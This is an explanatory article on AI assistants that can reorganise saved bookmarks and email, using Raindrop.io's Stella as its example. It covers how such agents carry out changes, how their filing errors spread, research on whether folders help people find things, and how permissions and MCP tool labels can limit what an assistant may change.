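# AI assistants that can reorganise a user's bookmarks and other saved data: permissions, mistakes and how much autonomy to grant

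## What does an assistant with write access do that a chatbot does not?

An AI assistant with write access takes a request in ordinary language and carries it out by changing data that a person has saved. It may sort bookmarks into folders, merge labels, archive old email or delete files. Write access is permission to create, edit, move, merge or delete stored data, not just read it. Most people first used language models as chatbots, which answer questions without changing the user's saved data. Software companies now build the same kind of model into the services that store this data, and some let the model reorganise it.

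Bookmark managers are a simple example. Raindrop.io, an online service for saving links, holds close to a billion bookmarks, by the company's count in *Meet Stella*, the February 2026 post that introduced its assistant. Stella answers questions about what a user has saved, and it can also sort, tag, move and merge items.

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a folder or move anything by itself. To let it act, developers give it a list of operations and a fixed format for requesting one. When the model's output contains a request in that format, known as a tool call, ordinary software carries it out. For instance, the model might request "move these 40 bookmarks to Travel", and the software would then move them.

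An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop. The software gives the model the user's request and a list of tools, and the model produces a call. The software runs the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces the next call, and the loop stops when it writes an answer to the user instead. Because nobody scripts the sequence of calls, an agent can handle requests its developers never thought of, but they also cannot list beforehand everything it will do.

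An assistant can work as an agent without write access. If someone asks for an article on morning routines from last spring, the assistant might search three times, open two pages and reply with a link, all without changing the library. For the user, such a system is still a chatbot because it can only return text.

Raindrop.io users can group bookmarks by collection or by tag. A collection works like a folder, and according to the help page *Collections*, every bookmark sits in exactly one. Bookmarks saved without a chosen collection go to an inbox named Unsorted. A bookmark can have many tags. Adding a tag therefore gives the user another way to find a bookmark, while moving the bookmark removes it from its previous collection. A user who wants the same page in two collections has to save it twice.

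### From suggestions to an assistant

Raindrop.io added AI features in stages before introducing Stella. On 25 April 2024, it began suggesting collections and tags to paying subscribers when they saved a bookmark or edited an unsorted one. The suggestions appeared above the form fields, and users could pick one or ignore them. In its announcement, *AI Suggestions*, the company promised to suggest only collections and tags the user had already made, saying that the labels other services invent tend to be too generic. In August 2024, it began suggesting new tags as well, according to the changelog in the collection of help pages that opens with *Articles*.

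A page of organisation tips followed on 14 May 2024. For this page, the software had already gone through the library and prepared batches of unsorted bookmarks to move, misplaced ones to correct, and tags to add or simplify. The user could change a proposed collection, leave out individual bookmarks and apply the rest in a few clicks.

Stella replaced that page on 5 February 2026, at first only in the web app. When the model makes a suggestion for a single bookmark, the user can see the page and has one small choice to make. For the tips, the company had fixed the kinds of change, and the model filled them in. With Stella, the user types a request, and the model works out which operations to perform and on which items. The help page *Ask Stella* includes the sample request "Suggest a better structure for my library", which could lead to anything from one renamed folder to a new set of folders.

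Some of the other sample requests only read saved data, such as showing duplicate bookmarks, finding broken links or comparing two articles. Others change it, such as tagging the articles on Formula 1 by team, merging "recipe" with "recipes" or sorting the Unsorted inbox into collections. The user types all of them into the same chat box, so one verb in the request can be the only difference between using a chatbot and using an assistant with write access.

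At launch, Stella ran on GPT OSS, an OpenAI model that anyone may download and run. On 11 September 2026, Raindrop.io announced a switch to DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, which it described as more capable. The company says that it hosts the model on its own infrastructure, that users' data never leave its servers and that nobody trains on them. "Its own" may not mean that the company owns the hardware, since the security page in the *Articles* collection places all stored data on Amazon Web Services machines in Frankfurt, which are presumably rented. These privacy claims cover only Stella. Users can also connect ChatGPT or Claude to the same library through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an outside assistant use another service's tools, and whatever those assistants fetch then goes to OpenAI or Anthropic.

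Stella does nothing until someone opens a chat and asks. In *Meet Stella*, the company rules out background processing. Users have been able to switch the assistant off entirely since late February 2026. The service automatically indexes new bookmarks so that Stella can find them a few minutes after the user saves them, but this indexing does not move any bookmarks.

Independent accounts of Stella in use are scarce. The fullest is *A bookmark manager with an AI assistant* by Bager, a tech journalist who had relied on Raindrop.io for years and expected little from another AI feature. Bager asked for everything in the collection on the risks of AI agents and got back a selected list with a short summary of each article. This worked "surprisingly well", in German too. Bager reports that Stella asks permission before it changes anything, but could not independently check the privacy claim. The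 heise online report *Raindrop.io "Stella"* is similar, but it carries the initials "jo" and shares whole phrases with Bager's blog post, so the same person probably wrote both.

The outside evidence most likely comes from one user, who was mainly impressed by the searching. Neither article reports how many moves were correct or includes a follow-up check of the library a month later. Both describe Stella when it ran on GPT OSS, before the change of model. Bager also does not use Stella very often. Claude, connected through MCP, searches the bookmarks automatically whenever Bager asks it to research something.

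### One request, step by step

Another sample request in *Ask Stella* is "find everything about Japan and move it to Travel". Raindrop.io documents what the user sees but very little about how Stella carries out the request, so the rest must be inferred from the usual design of such agents. The best evidence is *MCP server*, the page on the company's connection for outside assistants. It lists operations for finding bookmarks, fetching their text and changing their collection, and the company tells users that they can get all of Stella's capabilities through this connection. Stella may well use the same operations, though Raindrop.io does not confirm this.

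**Search.** To find the Travel collection and a set of candidate bookmarks, the model usually calls one tool to look up the collection by name and another to search the bookmarks. Raindrop.io does document that Stella searches by meaning as well as by keyword. Software of this kind normally turns each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. It turns the query into a list too, then returns the texts whose lists are closest to it. A search for "Japan" can then find a page about an inn in Hakone that never names the country.

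The method ranks bookmarks by how close they are to "Japan", and because the ranking has no natural end, the software or the model has to cut it off somewhere. A user who asks for "everything" therefore gets only the bookmarks above a cutoff they do not see. The quality of the results also varies. Raindrop.io at one point disabled its general search by meaning because the results were poor, and brought it back in June 2026. The company does not say whether Stella's searches were affected in the meantime.

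**Reading the saved text.** Raindrop.io keeps copies of the pages that paying users save, and according to its documentation, Stella relies on these copies to answer questions. heise online reports a limit of 300,000 characters per link. Raindrop.io does not document whether Stella also opens the copies when it sorts bookmarks or uses only titles and short descriptions. Opening them all would use many tokens, the units in which models measure text. At the common rule of thumb of four characters per token, a page of maximum length is about 75,000 tokens, and fourteen such pages exceed a million. Most pages are far shorter, but an agent would still normally skim the search results and open only the doubtful ones. Some bookmarks have no copy because the page requires a login, the file is larger than 70 MB or the site blocks automated access. For these, the model has only the title, the description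 and the user's own notes.

Selecting which bookmarks to move calls for the most judgement, and Raindrop.io's documentation doesn't explain how the model does it. A guide to Kyoto's temples clearly belongs in Travel. Harder cases include a ramen recipe, a Japanese grammar in PDF, an article on the Bank of Japan, and an essay on joinery that the user deliberately keeps in Woodworking. These are all about Japan, but none belongs in Travel unless the user meant the instruction literally. The model has only the instruction and the existing folders from which to infer what the user meant.

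The model now produces the tool call that would make the move. In the usual design, the software shows the user that call before running it. Raindrop.io describes this approval step in two ways on the same page. According to the passage on organising, the user reviews and approves changes "before anything is applied". Further up, the page states that "any big changes need your confirmation first", which leaves unclear what counts as big and whether small changes are made without confirmation. Bager's account supports the first, stricter wording. Since June 2026, users can also approve all the proposed actions at once.

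Up to this click, Stella has done nothing a chatbot could not do. The list of proposed moves is just an answer, and whether it is right or wrong, the user can discard it by closing the window.

After the user clicks to approve, ordinary software makes the change. Each bookmark's record lists its collection, and the software replaces the old value with Travel. Raindrop.io documents an operation of this kind for outside assistants, and Stella probably uses a similar one. If the user approved 40 bookmarks, all 40 move. The model then receives the result and writes a closing message, which ends the loop. That message is generated text, so Raindrop.io's caution that responses are "usually accurate but not guaranteed" applies to it too.

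### A wrong answer and a wrong change

Suppose a user has saved a page about a restaurant in Kyoto, with long descriptions of its dishes. The user asks a chatbot where the page belongs, and it answers "Recipes". The user finds this silly and files the page under Travel, or does nothing. Either way, the chatbot hasn't changed the library. If the user asks again tomorrow, the chatbot starts from the library as the user left it and may well get the answer right.

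A wrong answer from a chatbot, such as bad medical advice, can do harm, but a person has to read it and act on it first.

If the same model has write access and is asked to sort the 300 bookmarks in Unsorted, it makes the same mistake for the same reason, somewhere in the middle of the list. The user skims the proposal, approves it and is pleased to see Unsorted empty. The page will stay in Recipes until someone moves it. The user might spot it by scrolling through Recipes, but not by scrolling through Travel, because a folder doesn't show what is missing from it. The user may discover the mistake a year later when planning a trip to Kyoto, or may never discover it, because a person who has forgotten the restaurant won't look for it. Anyone who remembers it can still find the page by searching the whole library, so the loss falls on users who browse their folders.

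People misfile plenty of things by hand too, but they do it one item at a time with the page in view. With an assistant, a single approval can cover thousands of items. The company's documentation gives no accuracy figure for Stella, but if it were 98 per cent, sorting 3,000 bookmarks would leave 60 in the wrong place, with nothing to distinguish them from the other 2,940. Those errors would probably follow a pattern. A model that mistakes one restaurant page for a recipe because it mentions dishes is likely to do the same with the next, and the user's whole restaurant list could end up among the recipes.

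A mistake with a tag spreads even further, because renaming or merging a tag in Raindrop.io changes every bookmark that carries it. If an agent merges "turkey", used for Christmas dinners, into "Turkey", used for Istanbul hotels, it mixes the two sets of bookmarks in one call.

Some changes have effects outside the library. A bookmark moved into a collection that has a public page or other members becomes visible to other people. Raindrop.io users can also set up rules through IFTTT, a service that connects apps, and the *Articles* collection lists the arrival of an item in a chosen collection among the events that can trigger a rule. The company does not say whether a move by the assistant counts as a move by the user. If it does, one misfiled bookmark could send a link to another service before anyone notices.

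A wrong change also affects later work on the same library. The first version of Raindrop.io's 2024 suggestions drew on each user's existing collections and tags, and *AI Suggestions* describes the user's corrections as feedback from which the model learns. A restaurant that the user left in Recipes was therefore slight evidence that restaurants belong there. The company does not describe such learning for Stella, but a mistake can spread without it. An agent that checks what the user keeps in Recipes will find a Kyoto restaurant there, and may file a Tokyo restaurant in the same place next month.

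Deletion has a blunter effect, because bookmarks in Raindrop.io's Trash do not appear in search results. If an agent deletes the Kyoto page because it resembles another page, no search will find it until the user restores it. For someone who works as Bager does, with Claude searching the bookmarks during research, Claude's answer would have one source fewer. Nothing in the search results would show that the page was missing, so the person reading the answer would have no particular reason to check the Trash.

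## Does reorganising a person's bookmarks help them find things?

People usually sort their bookmarks so that they can find them again. An assistant with write access takes over the sorting, and its value depends mostly on whether sorted bookmarks are easier to find and whether that still holds when someone else has sorted them. Researchers in personal information management, the study of how people keep and retrieve their own documents, have studied both questions since the 1990s, though more often with files and email than with bookmarks.

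### How people keep bookmarks

For *Information Archiving with Bookmarks*, Abrams, Baecker and Chignell (1998) surveyed 322 people at a 1996 internet conference in Toronto and analysed the bookmark files of 50 volunteers. Roughly half of the respondents tidied their bookmarks in occasional cleaning sessions, 26 per cent never organised them, 23 per cent filed each bookmark as they saved it, and 7 per cent filed their bookmarks at the end of a browsing session.

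Volunteers seem to have put off organising their bookmarks until the browser's drop-down menu could no longer show them all at once, at about 35. Those with fewer than 35 had no folders, while those with more had roughly one folder for every seven bookmarks. Some respondents hated the work, and one said part of the difficulty was "creating stable categories in one's mind". Abrams and colleagues recommended that bookmark software should sort automatically.

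They also found that people seldom revisited their bookmarks. The median time since the last visit to a bookmark was about 100 days, although users had opened 96 per cent of their bookmarks at least once in the past year. The benefit of sorting therefore comes slowly, and the owner has months to forget where a bookmark went. The participants were internet enthusiasts and new-media researchers in 1996, before Google existed, so the figures may not hold for Raindrop.io users today.

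A later study, Boardman and Sasse's *Stuff Goes into the Computer and Doesn't Come Out* (2004), found the same reluctance to file. The researchers asked 31 people, nearly all university staff and students, to show them how they kept their files, email and bookmarks. Ten never filed bookmarks and twelve did so sporadically. Among eight participants followed for several months, 38.8 per cent of bookmarks were outside any folder, compared with 3 per cent of files. Participants cared less about bookmarks because a search engine could find the page again and because web pages tend to disappear. They also had far fewer bookmarks than emails, tens rather than thousands.

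Many participants left some bookmarks unfiled as reminders. If an assistant sorts everything in the Unsorted inbox, it also files the article the user left there to read at the weekend.

### Do folders help?

The best-known evidence against filing comes from email. At IBM, Whittaker, Matthews and colleagues recorded over 85,000 actions by 345 long-term users of one email program as they looked for old messages (*Am I wasting my time organizing email?*, 2011). The program offered folders, tags, search and threading, which groups a message with its replies. People who had built complex folder structures relied on them, but were no more successful at finding messages than people who hadn't. Search and threading made finding messages more effective.

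Popular accounts of this paper give two different pairs of times. Lifehacker Australia reports that finding an email took an average of 58 seconds through folders and 17 seconds by searching. Chris Bailey's *Stop organizing your email into folders* gives about 73 and 66 seconds for what it presents as the same comparison. The second pair probably compares people who filed a lot with people who filed little, since iTnews' *IBM says email filing a waste of time* describes folder users as slower and no more successful. Neither pair includes time spent filing. The users also chose how to look for each message, so they may have searched mainly for the ones whose wording they remembered.

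According to IDM's *The folder is not the message*, Whittaker and colleagues concluded that people filed email largely to clear the inbox, which they used to keep track of tasks. An assistant that files bookmarks could also clear clutter, even if nobody ever opened the folders. People didn't usually search for messages. IDM quotes the researchers as saying that scrolling was by far the most common way to find one.

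*Large-scale analysis of email search and organizational strategies* provides similar evidence from the logs of a popular web email service. People with larger mailboxes and folder structures searched more. Having more mail may well lead people both to build larger folder structures and to search more, but the folders evidently did not remove their need to search.

An email's sender, date and thread help people find it without a folder. Bookmarks have fewer such details. Files are more like bookmarks in this respect, and the evidence on files favours folders, provided the owner made them.

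For her thesis at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, *File sharing in retrieval perspective*, Noa Falk asked 275 people to retrieve 860 of their own shared files. Some files were in a common repository, while others had arrived as email attachments that each person stored separately. People failed to find 22 per cent of the files in common repositories and 13 per cent of those in their personal collections. Failure rates differed even more depending on who had made the folder. People failed 65 per cent less often in folders they had made themselves than in default folders, and less than a fifth as often as in folders made by others.

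*The scalability of different file-sharing methods*, a follow-up with 1,557 files and 289 people from a very different population, again found about twice as many failures in shared repositories as in personal collections. Larger collections and heavier workloads also hampered people more in shared repositories.

Most people use search only as a last resort when they look for a file, according to Steve Whittaker, first author on the email paper, in UC Santa Cruz's *Total recall*. He and Bar-Ilan researcher Ofer Bergman have studied the reasons for years. One is that a file stays in its folder until the owner moves it, so the owner can take the same route every time, whereas a search depends on the words that come to mind that day. Using brain imaging, they and their colleagues also found that people navigating their folders use the same brain structures as people finding their way around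 a physical place. Typing a query uses language areas instead, which may interrupt someone who is already reading or writing.

Falk's participants did far worse with folders someone else had made than with their own. This is the strongest evidence against letting an assistant rearrange a library that its owner knows well, because the assistant would replace the owner's folders with its own. The comparison isn't exact, since a colleague's folder also contains the colleague's files, and other people may change it without warning. An assistant might also explain its new structure when asked, which few colleagues do.

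Filing a new bookmark in a collection that the user created is a milder change, because the structure stays the same. However, Falk suggests that the act of organising itself helps people find things, perhaps because deciding where something belongs helps them remember where it went. If so, the owner would find a bookmark less easily after an assistant filed it than after filing it by hand, even if the assistant picked exactly the right collection. It is unclear from Falk's figures whether the benefit comes from making the decision or from having an orderly folder.

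Leaving saved items unorganised can also make them hard to find. In *Easy on that Trigger Dad*, Whittaker, Bergman and Clough asked parents to find photos of family events from more than a year earlier, and the parents failed to find almost 40 per cent of them. The researchers list rudimentary organisation and keeping too many pictures as possible causes. Photos are an extreme case because they contain no text to search, but many bookmarks have little more than a title such as "Home".

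### Early automatic filing

Programs that sort bookmarks are nearly as old as the web browser. In 1996, Yoelle Maarek and Israel Ben Shaul presented one that grouped bookmarks by page content. A page's content only partly determines where the user would look for it, which has been a problem for this program and all its successors.

A few years later, two IBM researchers tried a more modest approach with email. *MailCat* (Segal and Kephart, 1999) described an assistant that read the messages in a user's existing folders and learned which words were typical of each, giving more weight to words that were rare elsewhere. When a new message arrived, MailCat compared its words with these profiles and showed a button for each of the three most likely folders. The user clicked one or filed the message in the usual way. MailCat updated its profiles either way, so it could start suggesting a new folder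 once the user had put a few messages there.

Segal and Kephart simulated MailCat on six real mailboxes, two of them their own, with 14 to 66 folders each. The first suggestion was the correct folder for 59.8 to 81.1 per cent of messages, depending on the mailbox. The correct folder was among the first three suggestions for 80.2 to 98.1 per cent. The two extra suggestions cut the failure rate by roughly half or more.

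That improvement is available only if the user makes the choice. A program that files a message by itself must use its first guess, while a user can glance at the suggestions and pick the second or third. Raindrop.io's 2024 bookmark suggestions worked in much the same way. An assistant that proposes one destination for each of 300 bookmarks again relies on its first guess, although the user can still reject the proposal.

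### How accurately do language models file?

A language model can connect a bookmark for an inn in Hakone with a folder about Japan even when they share no words, so it should do better than a program that counts words. It still lacks information about what the owner uses the folder for. *PaperRouter-Agent* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five research students and their own libraries in Zotero, a program for collecting academic papers.

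Each student filed 20 papers with a simple system and again with an agent. The simple system gave the model the paper's title and abstract and the names of all the folders, then asked where the paper belonged. The agent first narrowed the choice to a few folders and then looked at samples of the papers already in them. Both used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The students decided which folders were correct and named any correct folder the system had missed.

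The researchers scored each system by the share of a paper's correct folders that appeared among its suggestions. The average score rose from 0.39 with the simple system to 0.61 with the agent when only the first suggestion counted, and from 0.57 to 0.83 when the first three counted. A paper can belong in several Zotero folders, but a single suggestion can cover only one, so the first-suggestion scores understate how often that suggestion was acceptable. The sample was only five students, and people who read academic papers may keep unusually tidy libraries.

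The simple system did not recognise "UKG" as a folder for uncertain knowledge graphs, which it could have worked out from the papers inside. It scored 0.09 on folders named after a conference or a year because it looked only at the subject of each paper. The agent, which checked the publication details, scored 0.50. Neither approach suits a folder named "To Read", since nothing in a paper shows whether its owner plans to read it.

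A newer model would probably do better with the abbreviations, but it would have no more information about the owner's plans. Bookmarks may be easier to organise than files, though. Boardman and Sasse found that 61 per cent of their participants' bookmark folders were named after a topic or interest, which a model can often infer from a page, whereas file folders were most often named after projects.

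Another difficulty is finding reliable answers to check a model against. *Measure Before You Train* (Lucca, 2026) compared eleven systems on 231 real emails in Italian and English. The systems had to decide each email's type and urgency, and what to do about it. Lucca points out that developers rarely know such an agent's error rate, because the agent itself wrote the labels stored with the messages. Checking against those labels would mostly measure the agent's agreement with itself, so Lucca collected labels from a person instead. On the unbiased sample, the leading systems did not differ significantly in cost, a measure that penalises missed emails.

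The same problem arises once an assistant has sorted a bookmark library. A bookmark's collection is no longer good evidence of where the owner wanted it. If a company counted every move that users left in place as correct, it would also count all the unnoticed mistakes.

Requests such as "Suggest a better structure for my library" require the model to invent folders and decide which belong inside which, not just pick an existing folder. *InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this with 150 tasks, each containing 36 to 60 short records from meeting summaries, software issue threads or design proposals. The agents received the records without their original folders, along with an instruction on how to organise them.

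Ou and colleagues scored each result by comparing records three at a time. If the original hierarchy placed two of them closer to each other than to the third, the agent's hierarchy should do the same. For example, two bookmarked pages about Kyoto should be closer to each other than to a page about Rome, whatever the folders are called. The score runs from 0 to 100, but it is not the percentage of records in the right folder. It includes a small deduction for needless folders that contain only one thing.

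The best of 45 combinations of model and software scored 83.2. None scored above 78 on meeting summaries or issue threads, but the best result on design proposals was 95.8. This was partly because the proposals were easier, since a simple program that grouped records by shared words scored 71.0 on them. The choice of model made a difference of about 27 points on average. The nine models tested did not include DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, which Stella now runs on.

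In all three kinds of material, the agents made more errors in the upper levels of the hierarchy than in the groups at the bottom. With the design proposals, nearly half of the results that Ou and colleagues analysed by level kept every proposal together but put some of them under the wrong owning group. The equivalent in a bookmark library would be a Kyoto folder filed under Work instead of Travel. The folder would contain the right bookmarks, but someone browsing Travel wouldn't find them.

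"Correct" in this test means that the agent reproduced the hierarchy in the public project records, though Ou and colleagues acknowledge that a different arrangement could be just as useful. Conversely, a model could organise personal bookmarks into a hierarchy that any librarian would approve of but that the owner finds confusing. None of these accuracy scores measures whether the owner can find a particular page a month later.

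### What sorting saves and what it disturbs

Firefox users have asked for automatic sorting for years, mostly because sorting by hand is tedious. In a thread that a user called Mutzu started on Mozilla's ideas forum, another participant described using ChatGPT to sort an uploaded file of bookmarks going back to 2010, including some that had never been in a proper folder. They said this saved "hours (days?)" of frustrating work. Someone else in the thread welcomed AI but called their own folder structure "sacrosanct". Mutzu considered chatbots too imprecise for the job and wanted a small model on the user's own computer to suggest a folder for each new bookmark, which is close to what MailCat did.

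Whether reorganising helps depends on how organised the bookmarks already are. Someone who has saved 2,000 links in one list has no filing system to disrupt, and even mediocre folders would give them a way to browse. But someone who has maintained folders for ten years remembers where many links are, so reorganising them could disrupt a system that works. It would also save little work, since most of the filing is already done.

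People who already keep their bookmarks in order may experience a rearrangement as damage. On 30 May 2023, a reviewer on the Chrome Web Store complained that a bookmark-sorting extension from the developer Kazina had rearranged hundreds of "perfectly organized" bookmarks without warning, and that there was no way to revert them. Another reviewer thought the extension worked wonderfully. The extension sorted the bookmarks bar by how often the user opened each page, not by subject, so the complaint is not evidence of how well a language model files bookmarks. It shows that an order can follow a consistent rule and still be useless to the user. Sorting by frequency may also move bookmarks as the user's habits change, which makes their positions hard to learn.

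Sorting can remove information from even a messy library. Abrams and colleagues noticed that a list in the order of saving also records what the person was working on, and that people tend to lose this order when they organise their bookmarks. Ten pages saved one afternoon while planning a kitchen might end up under Plumbing, Lighting and Shops. Each move would be defensible, but an owner who remembers "the kitchen links from March" could no longer find them together. Less is lost if the service can still list everything by date.

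### Searching instead of moving

The strongest objection to reorganising is that it may be unnecessary. If an assistant can search by meaning, as Stella does, it can find a bookmark in any folder, and the user doesn't have to guess which folder will make sense in two years. Whittaker describes filing as guessing what one's future self will need, and adds that "we're not very good at that". A search also leaves the library unchanged, so if the result is poor, the user can just search again. Search was also the part of Stella that impressed Bager most.

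AI assistants that read the library may need folders even less than people do. In an experiment in *Librarian Agents* (2026), an AI answered 435 questions using 49 collections of notes. It got 55.9 per cent right with the original folders and 57.7 per cent right when the researchers removed the folder structure but kept the notes, a difference well within the margin of error. However, it needed about 50 per cent more text to navigate the notes without folders.

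When the researchers kept the folders but shuffled the notes among them, accuracy fell to 51.7 per cent. The uncertainty on each figure is nearly three points, so the drop could be partly due to chance. If it is real, bad filing is worse for such an assistant than no filing. Someone who mostly reaches their bookmarks through Claude or ChatGPT would then gain little from a reorganisation beyond more efficient searches, and could lose accuracy if the assistant filed them badly.

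One argument for reorganising is that people browse. To search, people have to think of what they want, whereas opening a Travel folder can remind them of a restaurant they had forgotten. An assistant could meet part of this need without write access by listing the user's Kyoto bookmarks in the chat, grouped by district. But the list might be different next week, whereas a folder keeps its contents in the same place, which is what Bergman and Whittaker think people value in folders. Tagging the bookmarks instead of moving them would be a compromise.

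Sharing is a better reason to move bookmarks. Other people cannot search the owner's private library, so the links they need have to be in a collection they can open. Abrams and colleagues' respondents included a librarian who collected bookmarks for clients and a teacher who gave them to students as starting points. Such a collection has to make sense to its readers, and the owner's memory of the old arrangement matters less. Sharing therefore supports preparing one collection for an audience, but not reorganising the rest of the library.

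Search also doesn't remove clutter. Five copies of a recipe, or a link to a page that no longer exists, stay in the library until someone deletes them. Participants in the Mozilla thread asked for dead links to be cleared automatically. This work is tedious and depends much less than sorting does on the owner's sense of where things belong. Duplicates need more care, because a Raindrop.io user may have saved a page twice on purpose, to have it under both Recipes and Japan. An assistant that deletes one copy would remove the page from one of those places.

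## Which permissions does the assistant need, and how finely can they be divided?

An assistant that removes duplicates must be able to delete bookmarks, while one that only searches needs no write access. Least privilege, an old principle in computer security, is to grant only the permissions a task needs. This limits the damage from a mistake, whatever its cause. If a model misreads "show me my duplicates" as a request to delete them, the bookmarks are safe unless the model has a tool for deleting. Users can follow the principle more closely when a service divides its permissions more finely.

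### Raindrop.io's 21 tools

In May 2026, Raindrop.io offered outside assistants 21 tools through MCP. According to *MCP server*, nine of them only read data. These search the user's bookmarks, collections, tags and highlights (passages marked in a saved page), fetch a page's full text, and look up account details and frequent keywords. Two of the nine look for bookmarks that don't fit their collection or have unsuitable tags, but correcting them requires another tool.

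The other twelve change the library. Three create, edit and delete bookmarks, and another three do the same for highlights. Four create, edit, merge and delete collections, and two rename, merge or delete tags. Going by the company's descriptions, four common tasks need very few of them.

| Task | Tools that only read | Tools that change the library | What else those tools can do |
|---|---|---|---|
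| Finding a bookmark | `find_bookmarks`, plus `fetch_bookmark_content` if the answer depends on the saved text | None | Nothing |
| Tagging bookmarks | `find_bookmarks`, `find_tags` | `update_bookmarks` | Move bookmarks, rewrite titles and notes |
| Moving bookmarks | `find_bookmarks`, `find_collections` | `update_bookmarks` | Change tags, rewrite titles and notes |
| Removing duplicates | `find_bookmarks` | `delete_bookmarks` | Delete any other bookmark, permanently if it is already in the Trash |

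These tasks require only two of the twelve tools that change the library. An assistant that tags articles doesn't need to merge collections or delete highlights, so a user could withhold those tools without losing anything.

The two remaining tools are broad. `update_bookmarks` edits a bookmark's title, note, tags and collection, so a user who wants an assistant to add tags must also let it move any bookmark and overwrite any note.

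A software filter between the model and Raindrop.io could make the distinction. Each tool call contains the tool's name and the values to change, so the filter could allow calls that only change tags and refuse any that specify a collection. Raindrop.io's documentation doesn't describe such a filter, and most users won't write one.

The list has no tool for finding duplicates, so the assistant has to fetch bookmarks, compare their addresses and call `delete_bookmarks` on the copies it considers surplus. A cautious user could withhold that tool and ask the assistant to tag suspected duplicates "duplicate?" instead. The user could then delete them by hand in a few clicks, because the tag gathers them in one list. The assistant would need permission to edit bookmarks but not to delete them. A page saved on purpose under both Recipes and Japan would stay in both places until the user had looked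 at it.

Other requests need more access. Merging "recipe" with "recipes" takes `update_tags`, which can rename or merge any tag in the library. An assistant asked to suggest a better structure and then carry it out may need all four tools that change collections as well as `update_bookmarks`. The smallest sufficient set of tools therefore depends on the request, which the user hasn't made yet when connecting the assistant. To follow least privilege strictly, the user would have to change the permissions before each task, which few people would bother to do.

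### What signing in grants

ChatGPT, Claude and other outside programs get access to a Raindrop.io account through OAuth, a common procedure that lets the user grant access without sharing a password. The program sends the user to Raindrop.io's website. If the user agrees there, Raindrop.io issues a token, a string of characters that the program includes in every later request. Many services let the program request a particular scope during this process. A scope is the set of operations and items that the permission covers, such as reading messages but not sending them.

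Raindrop.io's developer documentation mentions no scopes. The request described in *Obtain access token* has three parameters: the address the user is sent back to, the program's identifier and the type of response. The user then decides whether to grant the program access to "his Raindrop.io data", and can't allow searching without also allowing deleting.

That documentation covers the company's general programming interface, so the MCP sign-in could offer more choice, but *MCP server* describes none. The MCP connection also accepts the general tokens. In *Claude*, a short guide to making such connections read-only, the developer Arne Hartherz warns that signing in to a service through Claude sets up "a connection with full permissions", which the user has to restrict afterwards.

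The access is also long-lasting. An ordinary Raindrop.io token expires after two weeks, but the program can renew it without involving the user. Raindrop.io also issues test tokens that don't expire, meant for developers working with their own account. Someone who pastes one into an agent's settings to skip the sign-in has probably given the agent permanent access to the whole library.

MCP doesn't require services to work this way. The current specification, set out in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), lets a server show each program only the tools that its granted scopes permit. Raindrop.io could therefore offer a read-only sign-in that hides the twelve tools for changing the library.

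Anthropic's *Contentful MCP* describes how administrators of Contentful, a service for managing website content, can choose which tools AI programs get in each workspace. For example, a marketing team that checks content can have read-only access, while developers get write tools. GitHub, which hosts software projects, also has a read-only mode. About 17 per cent of users turn it on, the standard's maintainers report on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. The figure doesn't show how many of the other 83 per cent need write access and how many never noticed the setting. Either way, an optional read-only mode protects only a minority of users.

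### How Chrome and Gmail divide the same powers

Bookmarks kept in a browser have even coarser permissions. Google lists a single bookmarks permission for Chrome extensions, with the warning "Read and change your bookmarks". It has no read-only version, although Google separates reading from changing for other features, such as accessibility settings and the clipboard. An extension that only searches bookmarks or checks for dead links therefore also gets permission to rearrange and delete all of them, and the user sees the same warning as for one that reorganises everything.

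Google's *Permissions requested by apps and extensions* rates access to bookmarks as a low alert, below access to the user's data on websites. This ranking makes sense for privacy, since a bank account is more sensitive than a list of links, but it doesn't reflect how much work a bad rearrangement could undo. The reviewer who lost the order of hundreds of bookmarks to a sorting extension in 2023 had presumably clicked through this warning.

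Gmail has much finer divisions. Google offers developers over a dozen scopes, and a program that tidies email might ask for any of these:

- `gmail.metadata` covers labels and message headers such as the sender, but not the text of the message.
- `gmail.readonly` lets a program view messages and settings without changing them.
- `gmail.modify` covers reading, writing and sending email, and rules out immediate permanent deletion.
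- The full mail scope covers all of this and permanent deletion too.

The distinction between the last two is the most useful for an assistant with write access. Google tells developers to request the full scope only if their program must delete messages immediately, bypassing the trash. The delete command requires that scope, and Google's *Method* page for it advises developers to use the trash instead because the deletion can't be undone. If an agent with `gmail.modify` sends the command, Gmail's servers reject it, whether the model misunderstood the user or forgot an instruction. Raindrop.io's `delete_bookmarks` tool, by contrast, can both move bookmarks to the Trash and delete them permanently.

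An assistant that archives old newsletters in Gmail would normally request the `gmail.modify` scope, which also lets it send email in the user's name and move every message to the trash. No Gmail scope is limited to a single label or to messages older than a year, so the assistant gets access to the whole mailbox or none of it.

Google also limits some permissions by time. Certain Gmail scopes for add-ons apply only while the add-on is running or the user is interacting with it, and one Chrome permission gives an extension temporary access to the current tab after the user clicks. A bookmark service could similarly grant write access for one clean-up session only. This would suit people who tidy only occasionally.

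### Labels that describe a tool

A service can also distinguish its MCP tools by attaching labels, formally called annotations, that describe what each tool does. `readOnlyHint` indicates whether a tool leaves data unchanged. For a tool that changes data, `destructiveHint` indicates whether it can do more than add to it. The labels date from March 2025, and the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to them among the revisions of 28 July 2026.

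The client (the program the user talks to, such as ChatGPT or Claude) can use these labels to decide when to ask for approval. It might run a read-only tool straight away but show a warning before running a destructive one. Under the specification, the client should treat a tool with no labels as one that can change data destructively. The Model Context Protocol maintainers admit that many services leave the labels out and that clients differ in how strictly they follow these cautious defaults.

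"Destructive" has a broad meaning in these labels because the maintainers contrast it with "additive". A tool that overwrites a bookmark's title counts as destructive, even if the user remembers the old title and can retype it. In the stricter sense, a change is destructive only if nobody can rebuild the earlier state from what remains. A client that relies only on the label can't distinguish a move that one click can reverse from a permanent deletion.

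Each tool also has only one set of labels, however many things it can do. `update_bookmarks` must have the same `destructiveHint` whether it adds a tag or replaces a note. If Raindrop.io labels it destructive, the client may ask the user to confirm every harmless tag. If it doesn't, the client may let the model overwrite notes without a warning. A group set up by the maintainers is discussing, among other things, whether clients should evaluate some labels when the tool is called.

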